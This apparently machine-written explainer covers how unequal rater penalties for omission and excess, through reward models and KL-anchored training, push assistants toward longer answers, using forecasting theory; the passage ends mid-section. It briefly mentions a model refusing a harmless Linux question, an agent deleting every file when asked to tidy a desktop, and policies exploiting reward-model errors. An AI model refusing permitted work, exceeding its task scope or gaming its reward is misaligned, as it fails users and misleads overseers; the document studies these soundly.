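# How Unequal Penalties for Omission and Excess Shape Trained AI Assistants

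## What are omission and excess, and how do ratings train an assistant?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, which are programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Their makers first train them to continue ordinary text and then to answer people usefully. Much of this later training relies on ratings. A person or another model judges which of several possible answers is better, and the training makes answers like that one more likely. An answer can leave out something its reader needed (omission) or include more than the reader needed (excess). If raters penalize one of these errors more than the other, the assistant may well learn to avoid that error more strongly.

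Suppose someone asks an assistant how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk, and needs three facts. The egg takes about six minutes, the timing starts when it goes into water that is already boiling, and it should go into cold water afterwards so that it stops cooking. The assistant could reply "About six minutes" and stop. It could give all three facts in two sentences. Or it could give the three facts and then add the time for a hard yolk, an adjustment for altitude, a way of peeling, a test for freshness, how long eggs keep, their protein content, a warning about runny eggs in pregnancy, some serving ideas and an offer to plan a week of breakfasts.

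The short reply may ruin the egg. Someone who starts with cold water and counts six minutes from there will get a nearly raw egg, and nothing in the reply warns them. Users often don't ask about an omission because they can't see that anything is missing. The long reply takes time and attention to read while the egg sits in the pan, and it may make the one number that mattered hard to find. Extra text can also cost money. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, warns against redundant text partly because developers who build products on the models generally pay by the token, a word or piece of a word.

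A rater who only compares the replies has no egg on the stove and suffers none of these harms. The short reply is clearly missing something when the long one is there to show it, while the nine extra items take the rater perhaps twenty seconds to skim and may even pass for thoroughness. The two-sentence reply ought to do better against the long one, but a rater who does not know this user cannot be sure that the extras are useless. Most people don't need the pregnancy warning, for example, but for a few it is the most important line in the answer. Careful raters may allow for all this, but the replies still affect them differently than they affect the user, and the training uses only the raters' judgments.

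Recall and precision, two measures from the study of search engines, measure the two errors separately. Recall is the share of the items the user wanted that appear in the answer. Precision is the share of the answer's items that are both wanted and correct. "About six minutes" has a recall of one third and perfect precision. The two-sentence reply is perfect on both. The long reply has perfect recall, but the user wanted only three of its twelve items, so its precision is a quarter. A rater who cared only about recall would score the long reply and the two-sentence reply equally.

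### How much to say, whether to answer, how much to do

Omission means leaving out something the user needed. Excess means content or action beyond what the user needed, whether redundant, irrelevant or unrequested. Both depend on the user, so a sentence that is excess for one user can be necessary for another.

The egg question is about how much to say. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* lists reasons for longer responses (thorough, informative answers and immediately usable work, such as a complete email) and for shorter ones (limits on output and the waste of redundant text). Its worked examples include responses that say too little and responses that say too much. In one, a user asks for a list of every week between two dates about five months apart, and the assistant offers to count the weeks instead. In another, a user asks a follow-up question about code, and the assistant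 repeats the installation instructions from the previous message. OpenAI has since revised the *Model Spec*, most recently in August 2026 according to its *Model Release Notes*.

An assistant must also choose whether to answer at all. Abstention means saying "I don't know" or otherwise declining, and it is an omission when the model could have answered the question. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a well-known example from early chat models, in which a user asks how to kill a Linux process (stop a running program) and the model refuses because it treats the request as harmful. The corresponding excess is an answer given without adequate grounds. If a user asks how long to boil an ostrich egg, a confident wrong number is worse than no answer. Refusing to help build a weapon is different because the reason is the danger to other people, not what the user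 needed.

Omission and excess also apply to how much an assistant does. Many assistants now work as agents that edit files, run commands and send messages. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, says requests should be read "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several, so a single word can be too little. Someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its content rewritten. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug, it should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them.

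OpenAI is stricter about actions than about words. The assistant must stay within the agreed scope even when going beyond it seems to be in the user's interest, and it should ask if a wider scope would help. OpenAI's example of a misunderstood task is an assistant that is asked to "clean up my desktop" and deletes every file. The strictness makes sense because excess actions can do far more harm than excess text, which a reader can skip. A rater who checks only whether the requested job got done may miss the excess actions entirely.

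### From ratings to behaviour

The standard recipe, which Lambert traces to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train the model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it replies to a question when it might otherwise just continue the text. They then collect preferences and train a second model to predict them. Finally, they use the second model to train the assistant.

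Training on ratings uses preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label showing which the rater preferred. Raters are often paid contractors, though companies sometimes ask ordinary users to pick between two answers. Many interfaces let the rater mark how strongly one answer beats the other, for example on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training. The label doesn't record why an answer lost. A reply that lost because it left out the cold water looks the same in the data as one that lost because it went on about protein, and the only way to tell which fault loses more often is to compare a large number of pairs.

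The label is also relative. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternatives on the screen, so it may be incorrect. If both replies ramble, the rater still chooses one of them.

Human ratings are slow and expensive, and the last stage of training needs scores for many new answers. Developers therefore train a reward model, usually an adapted copy of the language model, to give any answer a single score, with the preferred answer in each pair scoring higher. The reward model then scores answers in place of the raters. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compressing many context-dependent considerations into one number, which preserves easily measured features such as verbosity better than subtle ones. Researchers use the term "length bias" when a rater or reward model favours longer answers even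 though the extra length adds no value.

The assistant under training is called the policy. It can be pictured as a probability distribution over answers. To the egg question, it might give the short reply one time in ten, the two-sentence reply five times and the long one four. Reinforcement learning draws answers from the policy, obtains a score for each, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score usually applies to the whole answer, so a useless paragraph in a high-scoring reply becomes more likely along with the useful ones, at least until the policy also produces versions without it that score equally well. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this step, scores each sampled answer against others to the same prompt, as *Range-GRPO* (2026) explains. Another common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips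 the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the preference pairs.

The reward model has errors, and a policy trained only to maximise its score may exploit them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for the KL anchor, a penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Lambert reports that most RLHF systems still used such a penalty in 2026.

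The anchor affects the length of answers as well as protecting against errors. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that, under the anchor, high-reward answers gain probability only relative to their starting probability. If the starting model almost never gives the two-sentence reply, a reward that favours that reply has to raise it from a very low probability. If the starting model already rambles, the anchor preserves some of the rambling.

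The rater can also be a judge model, a language model that picks the better of two answers or scores one. Much of the appeal is that judge models are cheaper. Lambert puts a human preference label at a dollar or more and a label from a strong model at under a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while model labels are consistent but more biased. This difference is important for omission and excess because noise tends to average out over many labels and consistent bias does not.

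Developers often give the judge model a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for a particular prompt. Rubrics extend training to questions in fields such as medicine where no program can simply check the answer. A rubric for the egg question might give five points for the right time, four for saying when to start counting, two for the cold water, and a small penalty for advice unrelated to boiling. The first three criteria are presence-based, meaning that an answer satisfies them by including something, and the last is absence-based, meaning that an answer satisfies it by leaving something out. The judge model decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and a weighted total becomes the reward. In the version that *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, an answer earns credit both for the desirable properties it has and for the undesirable ones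 it avoids.

Whoever writes the rubric decides in advance how much each error counts, and the writer is often a model too. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), language models wrote seven to twenty items for each medical or scientific question and labeled each one Essential, Important, Optional or Pitfall. Lambert reproduces a prompt for generating such rubrics. It defines Essential items as facts or safety checks whose "omission invalidates the response". Conciseness is an Optional item, included only "if brevity is valued". The judge that applies the rubric is usually one fixed model, according to *Judging the Judges* (2026), so any bias it has affects every score.

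### One question in three parts

If raters punish omission more than excess, do assistants trained on their ratings end up saying and doing too much, especially when it is unclear what the user wants? Answering this requires three kinds of evidence.

Without training a model, an experimenter could test whether raters, human or model, penalise omission and excess unequally. The experimenter would have them mark some answers that lack a needed fact and others that include a useless one, then compare the marks. The result might well differ between a contractor with forty pairs of answers to get through, a specialist, and a judge model with a rubric.

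The best response to such raters is a question of decision theory. An assistant seldom knows exactly which items a user wants. If the egg question had not mentioned the yolk, a cautious reply would have given times for both soft and hard yolks, and one of the two would probably have been unnecessary. Under an asymmetric loss, which penalizes errors of equal size differently depending on their direction, it can be better to lean towards the error with the smaller penalty.

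Training may not reach that best response. The reward model may predict raters' preferences incorrectly, and the KL anchor may stop the policy well short. Training may also overshoot, making the assistant wordier than raters want.

A long-winded assistant is weak evidence about its raters. Even if they penalized omission and excess equally, the assistant may ramble because the model it was trained from rambled. Ratings can also push an assistant towards omission. When raters penalize a wrong answer more heavily than a missing one, they train the assistant to hold back, and enough of that pressure could lead it to decline questions it could have answered.

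## What should a forecaster do when one error costs more than the other?

An assistant must choose the length and contents of an answer before it is clear what the user needs. A baker who decides at night how many loaves to bake for the morning has the same kind of problem, which economists have long studied as forecasting under asymmetric loss. A loss function assigns a penalty to every possible error. To apply the theory to answers, we can treat the length of the answer as the forecast and the length the user turns out to need as the outcome. A forecast that is too low is then an omission, and one that is too high is excess.

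Classical forecasting theory assumes that the cost of an error grows with its square, whether the forecast is too high or too low. Under that assumption, the best forecast is the mean of the possible outcomes, and a good forecaster's errors average zero. Granger (2001), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function* (first published in 1969), objected that costs in economics and management are unlikely to be quadratic and are often asymmetric. Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2002), in *Estimating Loss Function Parameters*, give the example of a firm that loses sales, customers and reputation if it underpredicts demand, but pays for extra production and storage if it overpredicts, and these two costs need not be equal.

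Granger's main result is that when outcomes follow a normal distribution and the cost depends only on the forecast error, the best forecast is the mean plus a constant, the optimal bias. For a symmetric cost function, this bias is zero under fairly general conditions. If shortfalls cost more than overshoots, it is positive, so the forecaster should deliberately forecast above the mean.

The bias is constant in Granger's setting because the forecaster is equally uncertain every time. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, dropped that restriction because uncertainty in economic and financial data changes over time. An assistant's uncertainty varies too. It can be nearly sure how much to say about the capital of France and quite unsure how much to say about the causes of inflation. Christoffersen and Diebold showed that the bias should then vary from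 one forecast to the next. If the outcome is normally distributed, the bias depends only on the loss function and the outcome's variance at the time of the forecast. Otherwise, it can also depend on features such as skew. They found the exact optimal forecast for two asymmetric loss functions, and in both cases the bias grows with uncertainty.

### The best length when every word costs the same

The simpler of these two functions is linlin loss, short for "linear-linear". Each word of shortfall adds a fixed amount *a* to the loss, and each word of overshoot adds a fixed amount *b*. Machine-learning researchers often call it pinball loss. *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations* (van Eijk and Ghosh, 2025) uses the two names interchangeably.

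Let *q* be the number of words the assistant writes, and let F(*q*) be the probability that the user needs *q* words or fewer. The expected cost of the answer is

*a* × (average shortfall) + *b* × (average overshoot).

Now lengthen the answer by one word. With probability F(*q*) the answer was already long enough, so the new word is excess and adds *b* to the cost. With probability 1 − F(*q*) the answer was still too short, so the new word saves *a*. The expected change in cost is therefore

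*b* × F(*q*) − *a* × (1 − F(*q*)).

For a very short answer F(*q*) is close to zero and the change is negative, so it pays to go on writing. As the answer gets longer F(*q*) rises, and the change goes up with it until it reaches zero. Beyond that length each further word costs more than it saves. Setting the change to zero and solving gives

F(*q*) = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

The best forecast is a quantile of the distribution, the value that a given share of outcomes fall at or below. That share is *a*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the penalty for omission and *b* is the penalty for excess. With equal penalties, the share is one half and the best length is the median. If the penalty for omission is four times the penalty for excess, the share is 4/5, and the assistant should write an answer long enough for 80% of the people who might be asking. The distribution doesn't have to be a bell curve. Christoffersen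 and Diebold note that for any distribution, one can draw the cumulative probabilities and read off the value at *a*/(*a* + *b*).

Suppose that people who ask a certain kind of question need 200 words on average, that their needs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 80 words, and that the penalty for omission is four times the penalty for excess. The best length is then the 80th percentile, which is 0.84 standard deviations, or about 67 words, above the mean. That makes it about 267 words. If the assistant had a clearer idea of what was wanted, and the standard deviation were only 20 words, the same penalty ratio would add just 17 words, and the best length would be about 217.

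Aiming high reduces the expected penalty considerably. If each surplus word counts as one penalty point and each missing word as four, and the standard deviation is 80 words, a 200-word answer has an expected penalty of about 160 points and a 267-word answer about 112. The longer answer cuts the average shortfall from 32 words to 9 but raises the average overshoot from 32 words to 76. A user who sees only the surplus may well think the assistant is long-winded, and will be right about most answers.

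An assistant that added 67 words to every answer would be misapplying Granger's constant, because the bias that the theory recommends depends on the level of uncertainty. When the standard deviation is 20, adding 67 words gives a loss of about 67 units, compared with 40 for adding none and 28 for adding the correct 17. Christoffersen and Diebold found more generally that a fixed adjustment suited to average uncertainty can do worse than no adjustment when uncertainty is low.

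The shape of the distribution can matter as much as its spread. If nine users in ten need 100 words and the tenth needs 1,100, the mean is again 200. At a cost ratio of 4, the best length is 100 words because that is already enough for 90% of users. The assistant should therefore write less than the average need, even though omission is penalized more heavily. Only a cost ratio above 9 would justify the 1,100-word answer. Raising the cost ratio never makes the best answer shorter, but it doesn't guarantee an answer longer than the mean.

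### When large omissions cost disproportionately more

Linlin loss treats the hundredth missing word as no worse than the first. This seems wrong for many answers. A user can often do without a few words of explanation, while someone who gets half of a set of installation instructions may have nothing usable. The other function that Christoffersen and Diebold solved, linex loss, allows for this. Hal Varian introduced it in 1974 in a paper on valuing property. If *e* is the number of words needed minus the number written, the cost is

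*b* × (exp(*ae*) − *ae* − 1).

The letters have new meanings here, where *b* only sets the scale of the costs and *a* controls how unequal they are. When *a* is positive, the cost of a shortfall grows roughly exponentially and the cost of an overshoot grows roughly linearly, hence the name linear-exponential.

When *a* = 0.021, the penalty for a 10-word shortfall is only about 15% larger than the penalty for a 10-word overshoot. For 100-word errors, the shortfall penalty is about four times as large, and for 200-word errors it is about 19 times as large. The ratio now depends on the size of the error.

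For a normal distribution the best forecast has a short formula. The average of exp(*ae*) is exp(*a*(mean − *q*) + *a*² × variance/2), and the expected cost is lowest where that exponent equals zero. Solving for *q* gives

*q* = mean + (*a*/2) × variance.

With a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 80, this again comes to about 267 words. With a standard deviation of 20, it comes to about 204, compared with 217 under linlin loss. Doubling the standard deviation from 80 to 160 doubles the linlin bias to about 135 words but quadruples the linex bias to about 269. Excess therefore grows with uncertainty under both functions, but by very different amounts, depending on how much harm large omissions do.

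### The newsvendor's rule

Operations researchers derive the linlin result from the newsvendor problem. A newspaper seller buys each paper for $1 and sells it for $5, and unsold papers are worthless. Each customer who finds the stand empty costs the seller $4 in lost profit, while each unsold paper costs $1. The seller should therefore stock enough papers to meet demand on 4/5 of days. Even with good planning, the seller will throw papers away on most days.

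The same calculation applies wherever someone has to commit to a quantity before knowing how much they will need. In *Inequality for the variance of an asymmetric loss*, Yamaguchi, Yamaguchi and Hori (2023) consider a buyer of electricity who pays for whatever goes unused and pays a penalty for any shortage. They calculate how much the buyer should add to or subtract from the demand forecast. They also prove that if forecast errors are symmetric and large errors are no likelier than small ones, the best adjustment reduces the variance of the cost as well as its average.

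It is sometimes sensible to bias a forecast downward. In *Residual Value Forecasting Using Asymmetric Cost Functions*, Dress, Lessmann and von Mettenheim (2017) studied car leasing, where the leasing company must predict a car's resale price when the customer returns it. Predicting too high a price can turn the contract into a loss, while predicting too low a price mainly puts off customers by making the lease look expensive. When they assumed that overestimates cost twice as much as underestimates, the best method that took this into account reduced the cost of errors by about 8% compared with the best conventional forecast. Building the unequal costs into the fitting of the model worked better than fitting an ordinary model and shifting its predictions afterwards.

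The newspaper seller could also decide one paper at a time. The hundredth paper is worth buying if the chance of selling it is above 20%. At exactly 20%, the expected gain (20% of $4) and the expected loss (80% of $1) are both 80 cents. Buying papers in order until the chance falls to 20% gives the same stock as the quantile rule. This version is more useful for an assistant, because an answer consists of separate points and the assistant can choose among them.

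### Which points to include

Suppose an assistant is considering whether to mention that eggs should go into cold water after boiling. It puts the chance that this user wants the point at *p*. If it leaves the point out, it risks an omission, and the expected cost is *p* × *a*. If it puts the point in, it risks excess, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *b*. Including the point is the cheaper choice when (1 − *p*) × *b* is less than *p* × *a*, which rearranges to

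*p* > *b* / (*a* + *b*).

The assistant should include a point if the probability that the user wants it is above a threshold, which depends on how bad omission is relative to excess. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so the assistant should include whatever the user probably wants. If omission is four times as bad, the threshold drops to 20%, and the assistant should include some points that the user probably doesn't want.

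This example has ten candidate points, which the user wants with probabilities of 95%, 90%, 70%, 55%, 40%, 30%, 25%, 22%, 10% and 5%. These add up to 4.42, the number of points the user wants on average. The table shows which points the rule keeps at several cost ratios. Expected precision is the average number of wanted points kept divided by the number of points kept, and expected recall is that same average divided by 4.42.

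| Cost of omission : cost of excess | Inclusion threshold | Points kept | Expected precision | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 2 | 67% | 3 | 85% | 58% |
| 1 : 1 | 50% | 4 | 78% | 70% |
| 2 : 1 | 33% | 5 | 70% | 79% |
| 4 : 1 | 20% | 8 | 53% | 97% |
| 10 : 1 | 9% | 9 | 49% | 99% |

Penalizing omission four times as heavily as excess, instead of equally, doubles the length of the answer. Recall rises from 70% to 97%, but nearly half of what the user reads is now excess. All of the change comes from the four points with probabilities between 20% and 50%. The assistant would include the 95% point and drop the 5% point under either ratio. If it knew exactly what the user wanted, every probability would be 0% or 100%, and the penalty ratio would not affect the answer.

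More uncertainty does not always produce more excess. It lengthens an answer when it lifts doubtful points above the threshold for inclusion, but shortens it when it spreads the probability so thinly that no point reaches the threshold. Suppose an assistant knows so little about what a user wants that it can think of twenty points, each with a 15% chance of being useful. A threshold of 20% excludes all of them, even though on average three would be useful. In that case, a clarifying question would probably be the best reply.

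The harm from omission or excess can also differ from point to point. Perhaps one person in fifty who asks about soft-boiled eggs needs the warning about runny eggs in pregnancy. The warning belongs in the answer if leaving it out would do more than 49 times as much harm to that person as reading it does to each of the others, which is quite possible. The rule also adds up the harm from each point as if the points were independent, but a ninth useless point can do more harm than the first if it helps make the cooking time harder to find. An assistant would then need a higher threshold for long answers than for short ones. Similar arithmetic gives a threshold for abstaining, with the harm from a wrong answer replacing the harm from excess.

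### When the bias is a fault

Statisticians use "bias" for any systematic error, even a useful one. Removing the bias here would raise the forecaster's expected loss. In the ten-point example, suppose each surplus point counts as one unit of loss and each omission as four. The average loss is then 6.18 units for the four-point answer and 4.33 for the eight-point answer. A user who really does suffer four times as much from an omission is better off with the eight-point answer, even though half of it is padding.

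Unequal penalties become a problem when they don't match the user's own. Suppose the rater minds omissions four times as much as excess, while the user minds them equally. The assistant does best with the rater by keeping eight points. But the user's loss is 3.88 units from the eight-point answer and 2.22 from the four-point answer, so the rater's preferred answer leaves the user 75% worse off. The assistant's reasoning is sound, and predicting what users want more accurately would not bring its threshold into line with theirs, so someone has to correct the loss function itself.

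A mismatch in the opposite direction is also harmful. If the user's cost ratio is 4 and the rater's is 1, the assistant keeps four points, and the user's loss is 6.18 units when it could have been 4.33. Judging whether an assistant is too wordy therefore requires comparing the rater's cost ratio with the user's, not just looking at how much the assistant writes. The user's ratio also varies from person to person. Someone reading on a phone while waiting for water to boil may have a ratio below 1, while someone writing a manual for a nursing home may have a ratio of 20.

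### Working backwards from errors to costs

If unequal costs produce a predictable bias, an observer might be able to infer the costs from the bias. Economists have tried this with official forecasts. The method is simple under linlin loss. A well-informed forecaster aims for the *a*/(*a* + *b*) quantile, so the outcome should fall below the forecast in that share of cases, and an observer can estimate the share by counting them.

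Elliott and colleagues applied a more general version of this idea to International Monetary Fund (IMF) and Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) forecasts of government budget deficits in the G7 countries. The IMF's current-year forecasts for Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States overpredicted the deficit in either 15 or 17 years out of 20. Under linlin loss, 15 out of 20 implies that underpredicting a deficit is penalised three times as heavily as overpredicting it, and 17 out of 20 implies a ratio of almost 6. For Canada, the estimate implied a heavier penalty for overpredicting. These samples are small, and Elliott and colleagues left out the European Commission's forecasts because the series was too short. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini, 2020) surveys later work by other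 economists that reports signs of asymmetric loss in the forecasts of European institutions.

Private forecasters show similar patterns. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) examined 108 participants in a quarterly US survey of professional forecasters. Ninety of them underpredicted output growth on average. On the usual assumption of symmetric, quadratic loss, close to 30% of the forecasters failed a test of rationality, where chance alone would produce 5%. Once the test allowed for unequal costs, about 5% failed. The asymmetry did not have to be large; a typical estimate was that predicting too much growth cost one and a half times as much as predicting too little.

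In a much smaller sample, the same economists compared forecasters by employer. The error costs they estimated were closer to symmetric for academics than for forecasters in industry or banking. This fits the idea that people with more to lose from errors in one direction shade their forecasts in the other, though the sample included only six academics.

All of these inferences assume that the forecaster's beliefs are sound. Elliott and colleagues showed that the standard tests cannot distinguish a rational forecaster with unequal costs from an inefficient forecaster with equal ones. The effects of unequal costs and misused information can even cancel out, so that an inefficient forecaster passes the test. Their own test checks whether a single cost ratio can explain the errors under a range of conditions. No single ratio should fit the errors of a forecaster who ignores relevant information.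 But Elliott and colleagues warn that the test has little power to detect such a forecaster in samples of this size, and they call for direct data on what forecast errors cost.

Someone who sees only the 267-word answer, or a thousand answers of the same kind, can't tell what produced it. It could come from a cost ratio of 4 with a standard deviation of 80 words, a ratio of about 2 with a standard deviation of 160, or a ratio of about 20 with a standard deviation of 40. An assistant with equal costs would also write 267 words if it wrongly believed that the average user needs that many.

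Estimates of the asymmetry also depend on the assumed form of the loss. In *Essays on Economic Forecasting Under General Loss Functions*, Monostoriné Grolmusz (2023), working with Robert Lieli and Maxwell Stinchcombe, reanalyzed the budget-deficit data and let the cost of an error depend on the level of the forecast as well as the size of the miss. In one example, changing the assumed shape of the loss alone moved the estimated asymmetry parameter from 0.46, where the two errors carry nearly equal weight, to 0.33, where one carries about twice the weight of the other. Loss functions that lean in opposite directions can fit the same forecasts equally well. Costs that depend on the level are very plausible for an assistant's answers, since fifty missing words matter more in a reply that needed a hundred than in one that needed two thousand.

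An observer who knows something about the users can do better. Lieli and Stinchcombe (2012), in *On the Recoverability of Forecasters' Preferences*, analyse yes-or-no forecasts, which have the same structure as the decision to include a point. They show how to put limits on the cutoff without seeing all the information the forecaster used. (Their printed formula for the cutoff swaps the two costs, but the loss they define leads to *b*/(*a* + *b*).) Suppose users want a certain kind of point 30% of the time and an assistant includes it 90% of the time. If the assistant's cutoff were 50%, users would have to want the point in at least half of the cases where it appears. That would be at least 45% of all cases, more than the 30% in which they want it. The highest cutoff that fits is 30/90, or one third, so the assistant's cost ratio must be at least 2.

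This calculation still assumes that the assistant's probabilities are right on average. An assistant that mistakenly puts the chance at 60% every time would include the point even if both errors were penalized equally. To rule this out, an observer would need to know the probabilities the assistant itself assigns, and these would have to vary enough to show where its choice flips. Lieli and Stinchcombe prove that locating the cutoff exactly requires cases arbitrarily close to it on both sides.

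## How does training turn unequal penalties into longer answers?

A forecaster who knows the penalty for each kind of error can calculate how far to shift a forecast toward the less heavily penalized side. An assistant is trained only on scores from a reward model that has learned from raters' comparisons, and the ratio between the penalties can shrink, grow or disappear during this process. The general results about reward models and anchored training come from published work, but the calculations that apply them to unequal length penalties are unpublished derivations from linlin loss.

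### What a comparison records

Suppose a rater needs *y* words and has to choose between an answer of 150 words and one of 300. If *y* lies between the two lengths, the short answer costs the rater *a* × (*y* − 150) and the long one costs *b* × (300 − *y*). The rater prefers the long answer when the short one costs more, which happens when

*y* > (150*a* + 300*b*) / (*a* + *b*).

With equal penalties, the cutoff is 225 words, halfway between the two answers. If raters penalize omission four times as heavily as excess, the cutoff drops to 180. If raters' needs are normally distributed with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 80, the long answer wins about 38% of comparisons with equal penalties and about 60% with the 4 to 1 ratio. Changing only the penalties therefore changes which answer wins most comparisons. The long answer can't win more than about 73%, though, because the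 other 27% of raters need fewer than 150 words and choose the short answer however much they dislike omission.

These percentages assume that each rater judges by their own needs, but a contractor usually judges for a user they know nothing about. If contractors all had the same rough idea of what users need and chose the answer with the lower expected penalty, they would all choose the short answer at equal penalties (76 points, against 108 for the long one) and the long answer at 4 to 1 (about 120, against 265 for the short one). The long answer's share of wins would then jump from 0% to 100%. Real raters probably fall somewhere between these two cases.

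The label records which answer won but not how much harm the losing answer would have done, so it can hide the cost ratio completely. Suppose two answers differ only in one extra point, which 30% of raters want and 70% don't. The version without the point wins 70 to 30, even if leaving it out would do those 30% serious harm. Under the inclusion rule, the point belongs in the answer at any cost ratio above 7 to 3. Voting in effect replaces the threshold of *b*/(*a* + *b*) with 50%.

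*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical case of this kind. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need to know about them. So ratings can produce omission even when omission is the more harmful error.

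The penalties affect a vote only when a rater must choose between an answer that is too short and one that is too long. A rater who needs 200 words faces that choice when the answers are 150 and 300 words long. Hardly any raters face it when the answers are 199 and 201 words long, and the longer one then wins about half the time, whatever the ratio between the penalties.

### One score for many raters

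Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a score *r* and that the chance of answer A beating answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 0.4 raises the higher-scored answer's chance to about 60%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible, so a reward model that matched the 4-to-1 raters would score the 300-word answer about 0.4 above the 150-word one.

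The reward model receives the prompt and the answer but not the identity of the rater. One rater may be certain that 120 words are enough and another certain that 320 are needed, but their pooled labels look the same as those of a single unsure rater. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard methods treat such conflicts as noise around a shared truth. Disagreement between raters therefore has the same effect as the newsvendor's uncertainty about demand. An assistant trained on the pooled scores will hedge between the two raters even if each knew exactly what they wanted.

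Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a fully flexible reward model, Bradley–Terry training on pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, which is each answer's average probability of beating another candidate. This ranking matches the ranking by average benefit to users if the hidden differences between raters add the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently. Differences in how much detail users need break that condition, because a user who needs a lot of detail rates short answers lower and long answers higher. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

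The resulting length depends on which answers the raters compared. Suppose the candidates are spread evenly over a wide range of lengths, and each missing word is penalized four times as heavily as each surplus word. If an answer is 10 words too short for a rater, the rater prefers any length from there up to 40 words more than they need, a range of 50 words. If it is 10 words too long, the rater prefers only lengths from there down to 2.5 words less than they need, a range of 12.5 words. A missing word therefore lets four times as many rivals beat the answer as a surplus word does. The Borda count peaks at the 80th percentile of needs, or about 267 words, which is also the length that minimizes expected linlin loss.

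Candidates in real training data tend to resemble each other because they often come from the same model. If their lengths instead cluster around 200 words with a standard deviation of 60, the Borda count peaks at only about 215 words. Most pairs are then so close in length that the penalties have little influence on the vote, and the peak moves back towards the median. The same raters with the same penalties can therefore produce quite different reward models, depending on the lengths of the candidates they compare.

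Because raters choose inconsistently, their choices preserve some information about how strong their preferences are. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose more reliably when one option is much better for them. A rater who badly wants an extra point nearly always picks the answer that includes it, while a rater who finds it mildly annoying sometimes picks that answer anyway. If the penalty is 4 for omitting the point and 1 for including it needlessly, on the same scale as the scores, the answer with the point wins most comparisons once 32% of raters want the point. That threshold is well below 50% but still above the ideal 20%, and noisier choices would bring it closer to 20%. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that many comparisons from one such user would reveal the strength of their preferences. In pooled data, however, users are not labeled and may each supply just one comparison,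 so nobody can estimate separate rewards for different kinds of user.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair of answers and discard the margin before they fit the reward model. If 60% of raters prefer the longer answer, the reward model is trained as if every rater did.

### From scores to lengths

Training then raises the policy's average score against the pull of the KL anchor, whose strength researchers usually write as β. If training could reach the exact optimum, the new probability of each answer would be proportional to

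(starting probability) × exp(*r* / β).

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in this form. Some other papers use β for the reciprocal, so that a larger β means a weaker anchor. Lamparth and colleagues also point out that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Readers therefore can't tell much about the strength of the anchor from β without knowing the scale of the rewards.

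The exponential can turn a slight preference into a large change in behaviour. In the earlier egg example, the policy starts out giving the short reply 10% of the time, the two-sentence reply 50% and the long reply 40%. If the long reply scores 0.1 above the two-sentence reply, which corresponds to winning only 52.5% of comparisons, and the short reply scores 0.1 below it, training with β = 0.05 multiplies the odds of the long reply against the two-sentence reply by exp(2), or about 7.4. The trained policy gives the long reply 85% of the time, the two-sentence reply 14% and the short reply less than 1%.

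To get a formula for length, suppose that the starting model's answers to a prompt have normally distributed lengths with variance *s*², and that the reward rises by *k* for each additional word. Multiplying the normal curve by exp(*k* × length / β) gives another normal curve with the same spread. Its mean is higher by

*k* × *s*² / β.

With a standard deviation of 60 words, *k* = 0.002 and β = 0.05, the shift is 144 words. This *k* is small, since an extra 100 words would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to only 55%. A model that started at an average of 200 words would still end up averaging 344.

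The formula resembles the one for linex loss, where the best forecast also exceeds the mean by a multiple of a variance. The linex formula uses the variance of what users need, while this one uses the variance of what the starting model writes. If the starting model always gave 200-word answers, the anchor would prevent training from producing any other length.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a more general result that doesn't require a normal distribution. When the anchor is strong, training changes the average of any bounded measure of behaviour by approximately that measure's covariance with the reward across the starting model's answers, divided by β. So a behaviour becomes more common if the starting model's high-scoring answers already show more of it than its low-scoring ones. For length and a straight-line reward, the covariance is *k*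 × *s*², which gives the same formula as before.

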